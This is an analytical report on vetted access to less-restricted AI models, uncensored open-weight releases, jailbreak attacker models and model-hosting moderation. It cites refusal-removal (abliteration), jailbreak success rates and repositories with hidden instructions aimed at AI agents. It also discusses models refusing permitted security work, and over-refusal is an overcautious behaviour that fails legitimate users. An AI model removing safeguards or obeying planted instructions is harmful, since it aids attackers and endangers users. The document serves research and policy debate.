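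OpenAI said its safeguards would still block stealing credentials, hiding from detection, keeping a foothold in a hacked system, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems. It is hard for a model to tell whether a system belongs to a third party. In the live-server example, the user names a web address, and nothing in the prompt shows who owns it. At this level, the job of checking permission shifts from the model to vetting, terms of use and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty, writing that wider access needs "stronger confidence in who is using the model" and "what systems they are targeting".

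OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be a much better hacker, and did not expect it to do better on every security test. Vetting therefore limited access to its lower rate of refusal more than to any extra skill.

### The programme by the end of 2026

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue users got the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer layer of classifiers that screens security requests. Daybreak Red users got GPT-5.6-Cyber, whose training had also changed. Both the classifiers and the restrictions from training had been causing problems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

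OpenAI measured the difference on its own set of advanced requests, which included chaining exploits together and getting past login checks. It counted how often each model went along with the request:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the classifiers raised the compliance rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the resistance to these requests came from the model's own training. The figures show that Blue helps defenders with everyday work but hardly at all with the most sensitive requests. The earlier specialist model had refused more than two-fifths of such requests even from approved testers, as security researchers had complained. The test measured whether the model complied, not whether the code worked.

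The limits on the top tier have also changed. In one of OpenAI's examples from August, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber declines, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agrees. Such a tool has legitimate uses in a penetration test, but it comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI said in May its safeguards would block.

As its models got stronger, OpenAI restricted the newest ones to higher access tiers. An OpenAI help page from late 2026 lists GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals for Blue users, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red users. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November announcement of its latest specialist model, describes a system trained to find and confirm flaws while staying within the scope its users set. Organisations need separate approval for it even if they already have Red access. Shao (2026) reports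 in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI started with so few customers because of fears that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults, hold a paid account, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. The programme is not open in every region. Reduced refusals are off until an approved user switches them on for a request. Approved organisations may use the tiers only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate route for companies that want to give their customers access, in which approved partners build the models into their own security products and services.

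### Anthropic's counterpart

Anthropic began with narrower access than OpenAI. According to The Decoder, about 40 organisations had Mythos in May, when OpenAI was opening its middle level to verified defenders generally. Anthropic also had a broader programme, but it offered reduced safeguards only on less capable models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos to the broader programme and divided that programme into three tiers.

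| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
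| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A penetration testing firm needs outside evidence that it does this work, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has recent client work.

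Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, the only tier in either programme whose published rules involve an outside body in deciding who gets in.

Every tier excludes mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console has too many people on a capped tier, all of its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some permitted requests refused.

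### Companies choosing their own examiners

When OpenAI launched its April programme, one of its representatives told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Vetting picks winners and losers even when the criteria are fair. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days and reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

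For network defenders, who gets access is mainly a question of fairness, because a rejected firm has weaker tools than an approved competitor. Published criteria help, especially when independent registries and accreditation bodies supply the evidence that applicants meet them. They help newcomers and lone researchers least, since neither company gives these applicants access to its upper tiers, however skilled they are.

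The objection is more serious when the outsider's job is to examine the company's own model. An evaluator who reports that the model is dangerous must ask the same company for access to the next one. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' research access programmes cannot replace independent access, because they reach too few kinds of researcher, lack funding and are not free of the companies' interests. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith.

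METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that it expected more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model. An independent evaluation can therefore be weak even when the company doesn't interfere with the results.

Testers chosen by a lab can still criticize its models. The fellows who studied Anthropic's helpful-only models published a list of the models' faults, including cases where they still refused. OpenAI, however, chooses which customers to quote in its announcements, and they are there to praise the product. It quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm, saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of intermittent effort. He may well be right.

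Defenders of restricted access can answer that someone other than the company could set the terms of access while the company keeps the weights private. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes some way towards this. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Models no riskier than ones already shown to be safe enough are exempt. Companies can provide this access remotely, without handing over the weights.

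The Code also commits signatories not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on testing and publication. But the companies still write the criteria for selecting evaluators, and may set stricter ones for the least protected version of a model. The Code therefore specifies more about what evaluators should receive than about who should qualify.

Its evaluators are also a small group. The work that OpenAI and Anthropic list for their cyber tiers doesn't include writing attacks on other chatbots or measuring what a model knows about biological weapons. A university researcher who wants a compliant model for either purpose has to win a fellowship, become an evaluator or download such a model.

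## The case for releasing them openly

Zhao and Dong built the Jinx models, public models with their refusals removed, for researchers outside the large AI companies. In August 2025 they wrote that helpful-only models are essential for assessing safety training and that only those companies have them. Others who publish models without refusals care less about research. Some want defenders to have the tools attackers already have, and some object to a company deciding what a model on their own computer will answer.

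### Checking the labs' claims

When a company reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability, outsiders usually have to take its word for it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before releasing these two open-weight models, the company retrained the larger one as an attacker might, to bring out dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of the level its rules call "High". It took outside experts' advice on the method but did not release the retrained models, so an independent researcher who doubts the result has to build a substitute.

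A sceptic could start from the version of the smaller model in Jinx. This would not allow a full replication, because OpenAI used its best training methods in its attempt, while Zhao and Dong removed refusals with a fairly simple recipe. But the sceptic could at least ask it the dangerous questions and mark the answers.

The argument is weaker for closed models. Researchers cannot learn what Claude would do without its refusals by studying an uncensored Qwen model, and only Anthropic can supply a version of Claude that would show this. Outsiders can use a public attacker model against Claude, but that tests Anthropic's safeguards, not its claims about Claude's underlying abilities.

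Even researchers who attack a model from outside need the company to tolerate it. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, planned to try their attacker model on commercial systems. OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, although they had a research access grant for red-teaming. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons and tested GLM-5.3-Flash instead. Red-teaming traffic looks much like an attack, so the suspension may have been a mistake. Either way, the study has no results for OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies whose claims most people would want to check.

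Zhao and Dong propose four uses for Jinx. It could write harmful examples for training safety classifiers. Red-teamers could compare safety-trained models with it, since a model that answers a harmful request much as Jinx does has a gap in its safety training. Researchers studying models' internal workings could use it as a baseline without safety constraints. In experiments where several models work together, it could play the critic or the member who won't cooperate. Companies already use helpful-only models for work much like the first three. The fourth use is less familiar, and an assistant trained to be agreeable would presumably be bad at it.

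The same paper's short ethics statement is hard to reconcile with the release. It cites OpenAI's gpt-oss card for the claim that current open-weight models are not capable enough to pose significant risks, and concludes that Jinx is mainly "a laboratory toy". It then says that nobody may deploy the models in production or make them accessible to end users, although the paper's first page gives the address where any end user can download them.

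Zhao and Dong also apply OpenAI's finding more broadly than it supports. The finding concerned one model and two areas of risk, measured against OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI did find that existing open models nearly matched its retrained version on most of the biology tests, but it tested those models without hostile retraining. Jinx includes versions of DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the finding does not establish that these are safe to release. Zhao and Dong also plan to extend the series as more advanced open-weight models appear, and a claim about the models of August 2025 can't be applied to those.

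Companies had described using helpful-only models without revealing the data or method behind them, which held back outside research. In response, Ko and colleagues published a training method based on open data, along with a test set. They accept that people could misuse such models, but would rather discuss the problem openly than have the models develop out of sight.

### Equipping defenders

The security argument assumes that attackers already have uncensored models. This is plausible, since 10a Labs counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. If attackers do have them, refusals mostly hamper people who follow the rules. A reader commenting under Hartford's *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* adapts the slogan about guns to argue that if uncensored AI is outlawed, only outlaws and corrupt governments will have it.

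Migel Tissera made the case for professional users on Product Hunt, a site where companies launch products, on behalf of WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of public models for security work. When someone asked how it differed from the large companies' models, he replied that it "intentionally" had no safety alignment. He wrote that honest penetration testers had "traditionally been locked out" of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

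WhiteRabbitNeo launched in December 2023, according to Kindo (2025), the company that sponsors the project. *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps* reports that version 2.5 was built on Alibaba's Qwen models and trained on 1.7 million samples of attack and defence data, up from 100,000 for its predecessor. A Kindo vice president told the outlet that it could write new attacks in more than 180 programming and scripting languages, though this figure does not measure the quality of the attacks. The project is now called Deep Hat. Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* makes a commercial case against refusals, which it says "break workflows and distort analysis".

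Kindo sells the product, but the complaint is fair, since OpenAI's standard model refused nearly all the advanced security requests in the company's own test. Vetted-access programmes have since met part of the need, but they opened more than two years after WhiteRabbitNeo came out, and freelance testers still can't reach their upper tiers.

Models that run locally also let testers keep sensitive data on their own machines, which vetted access to a hosted model can't easily match. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026) describes RedShell, a system that writes malicious code in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. Its developers chose fairly small open-weight models and did all the training and testing on their own machines so that no sensitive data would leave them. A tester who has promised to keep a client's weaknesses secret has good reason to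 want this. Anthropic's programme, by contrast, requires most participants to let the company keep their data.

Outside specialists had mixed reactions to WhiteRabbitNeo. Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys told SecurityWeek that its uncensored training data looked like the next step for AI in offensive security, and that he liked its open release even more. Another expert quoted in the article warned that criminals could misuse protective tools, and urged organisations to adopt strict rules before deploying them.

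The premise that attackers already have such models both supports and weakens the argument for release. If attackers can already download an equivalent, so can defenders, and one more uncensored copy of an old model does little for either. A release helps defenders noticeably only if it offers something new, such as WhiteRabbitNeo's specialised training, which attackers also get. Supporters of release therefore need a further reason to think defenders will gain more than attackers. Tissera's point about access is part of that reason, since criminals can fall back on stolen accounts and jailbreaks that an honest tester won't use. The premise also doesn't apply to the helpful-only versions of the companies' strongest models, which attackers do not have.

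### Control over one's own computer

Hartford's essay, which 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* dates to May 2023, makes a case for uncensored models that doesn't depend on their use in research or security. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he writes, and he points out that his toaster, car, lighter and knife do. He thinks popular public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions, and that OpenAI's safety training is pretty good for general purposes, but he objects to a model that still refuses when it runs on its user's own machine.

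Hartford gives examples of what such a user might want. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder. Adults may want erotic role-play, which is legal whether or not others approve. A curious person may want to know how a bomb works, which he considers completely different from building one. He holds users responsible for what they do with the answers, as they are with a knife.

The argument from ownership is a good one for changing and running a model. It gives less support to what Hartford did, which was to publish the changed models for people whose purposes he could not know. He could answer that each of them has the same right over their own computer, but some could use the models to write phishing emails, and the people who receive those emails would have had no say.

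Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a rebuttal of his essay and an answer to that rebuttal, and published both. According to the rebuttal, AI, unlike a toaster, can have effects across society and needs some form of accountability. The answer compares AI to driving, which societies allow while setting rules and holding bad drivers responsible. Drivers need licences, however, so the comparison supports vetted access at least as well as an open download. Holding people responsible also requires finding them, which is harder when the model runs offline.

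Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing refusals, also thinks of models as tools. He told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that criminal use follows from this, since people can use any tool in many ways. Ordinary tools don't encourage their users, however. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the research consortium NCITE, said some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

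### Whose values the refusals carry

Hartford also objects to the values behind the refusals. The public chat models of 2023 got their refusals from ChatGPT, which he judged to follow American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive slant. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. To make this possible, he proposes "composable alignment", in which a group starts from a model with no built-in rules and adds the ones it wants.

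The essay doesn't measure the slant. Hartford removed refusals and "biased answers" from his training data, but that doesn't make a model neutral, because someone has to decide which answers are biased. A reader asked under the essay whether removing them would simply push the model in another direction.

Ko and colleagues offer better evidence for a narrower version of the claim. They took 196 pairs of answers in which annotators had marked one answer as more helpful and the other as safe, and asked models to pick the more helpful one. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 19%, a version of Llama 3.1 with ordinary chat training scored 30%, and a helpful-only version built from the same base model scored 70%. The first two evidently judged the answers by safety instead of helpfulness. Across all the versions tested, models that refused more often scored lower (correlation −0.93).

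Existing safety rules interfered with applying a different standard. This supports Hartford's argument about composability, though the test measured caution about harm, not party politics.

The composability and ownership arguments also support different kinds of release. The composability argument treats the uncensored model as a component to which someone will add rules before anyone else uses it, while the ownership argument treats it as the finished product. Ko and colleagues take the first view and say that their models are not meant to work as standalone systems. A public download serves both purposes, but people who download the model don't have to add any rules.

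Weidmann's political concern is who writes the rules, whatever they are. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and he finds the result intellectually stifling. He expects that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever".

Weidmann is right that the companies have kept nearly all of the choice for themselves, even in their vetted access programmes. But removing the refusals from a public model doesn't give the public anything like a laboratory's best system. NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, says open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which is a long time at the current pace. Weidmann's argument supports publishing the weights of strong models more than it supports removing their refusals.

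### What researchers publish and what they hold back

Researchers who build attacks on AI models have to decide how much to release with their papers, and they disagree about which part is dangerous. Besides Limbach and colleagues' attacker model, three projects from late 2026 show the range. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. *REPRO* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for successful attacks. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) concerns models that someone has secretly altered so that they cannot see certain text.

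| Work | Public | On request or by agreement | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbach and colleagues | Attacker model and code | | Attack prompts and the replies to them |
| Yu and colleagues | Defender model, training code, attacks with operational details removed | Full set of attacks | Attacker model |
| *REPRO* | Code, starting prompts, library of strategies | Successful attacks, for the companies affected | Successful attacks, for everyone else |
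| *What the Model Cannot See* | Method, detection tools, code for generating the data | Altered models | |

Limbach and colleagues give three reasons for publishing. They believe their attacker adds only marginal risk beyond existing jailbreaks, while making academic tests of safeguards much more reliable. They think awareness of weak safeguards currently helps safety more than secrecy would. The method is also simple enough that they see value in letting others reproduce it. They withhold the prompts because anyone could use those without skill or computing power.

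Their own results count against the first reason. An attacker trained on a different model succeeded against GLM-5.3-Flash on 92.5% of the harmful goals within 128 tries, compared with 27.5% for the better of the two earlier methods they ran. An automated judge scored these attempts, and the success rates fell somewhat after a human check. The improvement is still large, which makes the attacker more useful for testing but also makes it hard to call the added risk marginal.

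Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA take a similar view in milder terms, writing that access to red-team tools can, on balance, help developers build less vulnerable systems.

Yu and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice, withholding the attacker because their training produces better and more varied attacks as a by-product. In an automated search, the trained attacker succeeded on up to 15% of harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 21% to GPT-5.5. Before training, the same model succeeded on at most 8% and 11%. Because the training code is public, a determined person could rebuild something similar, so withholding the attacker mainly makes obtaining one slower and more expensive.

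Some researchers restrict more than this. *MechAudit-40* (2026) compares 40 ways of attacking models in one framework, which the researchers recognised would make the attacks easier to reproduce. They keep the altered models, the raw harmful outputs and the working attack records under controlled access. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) studies an abliterated version of a 320-billion-parameter model that was already public. The researchers withheld their code and the refusal direction they had computed. They concede that the paper helps attackers somewhat, but argue that it helps defenders more.

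Gating, which means releasing something only to people who meet a condition, is a compromise whose value depends on the condition. *What the Model Cannot See* limits the altered models to research use and requires approval of each request, because they are "directly usable artifacts". It makes the recipe public, on the grounds that the attack is easy to work out but good detection is not. *AutoRed* (2025) filtered a set of attack prompts and required users to accept a responsible-use policy before getting access. Many gates require even less. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users can often get into a gated Hugging Face model by agreeing to share their username and email address with its author. This lets the author see which accounts have a copy, but doesn't check what anyone wants it for.

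*REPRO* makes the usual argument that systematic testing does more good than harm, especially since simpler automated attacks are already widespread. It describes its release policy as an "ongoing judgment rather than a settled one". This also describes the field as a whole, because researchers still make these decisions one paper at a time.

### The comparison with penetration-testing tools

Computer security has faced a similar problem for decades. Researchers publish exploits, code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, often after warning the software's maker and allowing time for a repair. They also publish general tools such as Metasploit, a free framework with a large collection of exploits. Defenders run these against their own systems to check for vulnerabilities and confirm that repairs worked. Criminals use them too, and ransomware gangs have relied on pirated copies of Cobalt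 Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product. Many in the profession still favour publication, arguing that attackers would find or build equivalents anyway and that defenders prepare better for attacks they can try out. Criminal use alone doesn't prove them wrong, because it doesn't show how many break-ins the same tools prevented.

The comparison with software security works well for attacks on chatbots. A successful jailbreak is much like an exploit, because the developer can repair the weakness it uses. *REPRO* follows security custom closely by letting any company whose model it tested ask for the successful attacks, the model versions and dates, and the settings needed to reproduce the results. A published attacker model is closer to Metasploit, and it too becomes less useful to criminals as its targets improve.

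The comparison with disclosing software exploits fits uncensored assistants less well. An exploit loses most of its usefulness once the maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update. No update removes an uncensored model's ability to write phishing emails, and recipients have nothing to install. There is also no single maker to warn in advance.

Running a published exploit against a real network usually takes some knowledge, which prevents some misuse. A capable model can supply the missing knowledge and adapt the attack when it fails. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests this by giving models real vulnerable software and asking them to analyze the flaw, then demonstrate that it exists, then write a working exploit. The risk depends on how much more effort a person would need to turn the model's answer into a harmful capability. If a lot of effort remains, the model is similar to a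 textbook or a published tool, but if almost none does, the need for skill no longer limits misuse.

*CyberDualEval* accepts, as security professionals do, that the same help serves both maintainers and attackers. But it concludes that developers should run such tests before any public release, and that models able to produce usable attacks need explicit controls on their deployment. Once someone downloads a model, the only protections the developer can provide are those built into the weights.

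## The case for limiting their spread and making refusals harder to remove

Vetting controls who may use a company's own models, but it does nothing about the uncensored copies of open-weight models that anyone can already download. People who worry most about those copies want to act where it is still possible, which could mean developers changing what they publish, websites refusing to host some altered versions, and companies that run such versions for customers checking who is using them.

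### Proposals from counter-terrorism

One specialist in terrorists' use of technology argues that a model's knowledge limits how much help a terrorist could get from it. That limit rises with every generation, since a model that can reason like a trained chemist can also reason about explosives. Within the limit, the help a terrorist gets depends on whether the model refuses. Anyone can remove refusals from an open-weight model, and two models altered this way complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests in his tests.

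He first wants better tests. AI companies mostly measure safety in private, against standards they wrote themselves. He would have specialists in each threat build the tests and publish the results, and he would test for terrorism separately instead of assuming that cyber or chemical weapons tests cover it. The tests would score a model's willingness to help separately from its uplift, meaning how much its answers actually help, because a model that agrees but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that answers well.

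Before releasing a powerful model, its developer would also try to remove its refusals and report the results. If the refusals could be removed and the model was highly capable, he thinks the proportionate response might be a controlled release or no release. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI's version of the test is more useful because it measured what the altered model could do. Every current open-weight model would probably fail a test that measured only whether refusals can be removed. Researchers have already removed them from a model with a trillion parameters.

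His remaining proposal covers the companies between a published model and its user, such as hosting platforms and inference providers, which run models on their own servers and sell access. Inference providers would have to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale.

He insists that none of this is an argument against open weights. Organisations choose open models for their cost, privacy and control, and countries that will never build a leading laboratory can run them under their own laws. He would prefer developers to build refusals so deeply into a model that nobody could remove them without ruining it. No developer has publicly shown how to do this, and he expects that refusals in a thin layer on top of a capable model will always be removable. A strict version of his release test would therefore block many of today's strongest open models, even though he supports openness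 in general.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face already has rules that could cover some uncensored models. Under the policy archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the company can act immediately against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Another clause lets it moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria or process for this.

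Much depends on how the word "designed" is interpreted. Someone who abliterates a model designs it to stop refusing, but the people who download it may want it to write ransomware, explain how ransomware works or write a murder scene for a novel.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes how the company has applied the policy. In early October it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, that its uploader explicitly marketed for offensive cyber work. Other altered models from the same uploader stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users can get by accepting some conditions. So did a version by other creators, who claim that it produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it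 removed one model and left the others.

In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or abliterated. NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

If a site removes a model because of how its uploader describes it, the uploader can publish much the same file under a duller name, but marketing is still evidence of purpose. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the policy *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that encourage the use of AI for sexual images of children, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks the ban, GitHub looks at its context, including its configuration and marketing. This should work where a project's purpose is visible, but it helps less with a general-purpose model that its uploader describes only as uncensored.

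Enforcement is much easier when a file is designed to harm the person who downloads it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, covers five malicious repositories that security researchers at Malspark found, at least four of them labelled uncensored or abliterated. Two hid a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five. A copy of one, with the same digital fingerprint as the malicious file, remained on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

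According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a security partner scans the models on the site for malicious code. Such a scan can't show that someone intends to use a model for crime, because an uncensored model doesn't contain an attack but generates one when a user asks.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to judge

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, trace the difficulty of moderating models to the fact that a model is both content and a tool. It can reproduce parts of its training data, some of which may be illegal or under copyright, and strangers can use it in ways its uploader never planned. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to judge it, and the result depends on the prompts used.

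Suppose a platform put 100 harmful requests to every model and removed any model that answered most of them. It would remove models made for criminals, but also Jinx and some base models. It would leave up ordinary open-weight models, although anyone who downloads them can remove their refusals.

Hugging Face faced this problem before it had a content policy that covered it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and popular YouTuber, trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for far-right hate. He let the model post on the board more than 30,000 times and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors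 use it with a click. Staff eventually blocked access to it completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Delangue's first suggestion would have made the model harder to use without banning it, and platforms can still take similar measures. Hugging Face can make a flagged model less visible, turn it private or require users to request access. Such steps do little against determined criminals, who can remove refusals themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from offering the models to everyone.

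Hugging Face generally leans towards leaving things up. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value and describes a preference for helping users and uploaders resolve disputes, "intervening only when necessary". This suits cases where an identifiable person has a complaint, such as someone whose face a model reproduces. But people who might receive phishing emails written by an uncensored model don't know the model exists, so they can't complain about it.

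Efforts to limit the spread of models have gone badly even where a lack of consent should settle the matter. Civitai, a site for image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Its users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week after that report.

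### Companies that run stripped models

A company that hosts an uncensored model has more control over its use than one that offers the model for download. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes Abliteration AI, which made its own altered version of GLM-5.3 and sells access to it for offensive cyber work, red-teaming and testing AI agents, but does not offer the weights for download. The company can therefore identify its customers, log their requests and cut them off, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their vetted programmes.

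This control matters more as open models grow. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too large for a home computer, so most people could use a version with its refusals removed only if somebody hosted it. The counter-terrorism specialist fears that a provider in a permissive country will host one for anyone with an account. Duties on hosting companies would make that harder, but only where governments enforce them.

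### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals exposes less. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

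They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

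Abliteration does not help an attacker here, because it adds no knowledge to the model. The attacker needs suitable text, some skill in training models and rented computing power, which is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs under $100 if the attacker already has the text.

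The same paper tests filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Developers usually publish such models openly, and people could misuse them to design dangerous pathogens. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. Without filtering, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. With filtering, the same increase in size improved predictions only 36% as much for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses.

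Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost at most about $80. It required at least three times as much computation as for a 650-million-parameter model. Undoing a filter in a model hundreds of times larger might therefore cost a good deal more, but the experiment can't show how much.

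*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines data filtering with extra steps during training that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, for which the experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to a filter that costs $100 to undo, the cost would rise to $2,000, which might deter a curious individual but hardly an organised group. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the text the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

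Filtering training data also probably can't stop a model from using dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when, for example, a search tool had fetched it. A defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with documents in the prompt.

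### Moonshot's trimmed model

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. This time the aim was to limit hacking. During development, the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily, although Moonshot had not set out to train that ability. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version meant for release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

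The company then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. Each model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous Kimi model and a competing open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

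| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Filtering probably does less to limit hacking ability than biological knowledge because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can follow a large program closely enough to repair it already has much of the skill needed to attack it. Facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from everything else a model should know.

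According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot is not promising a harmless model, and its standard loosens over time because each stronger closed model makes room for a stronger open one. The closed models also have classifiers and monitoring.

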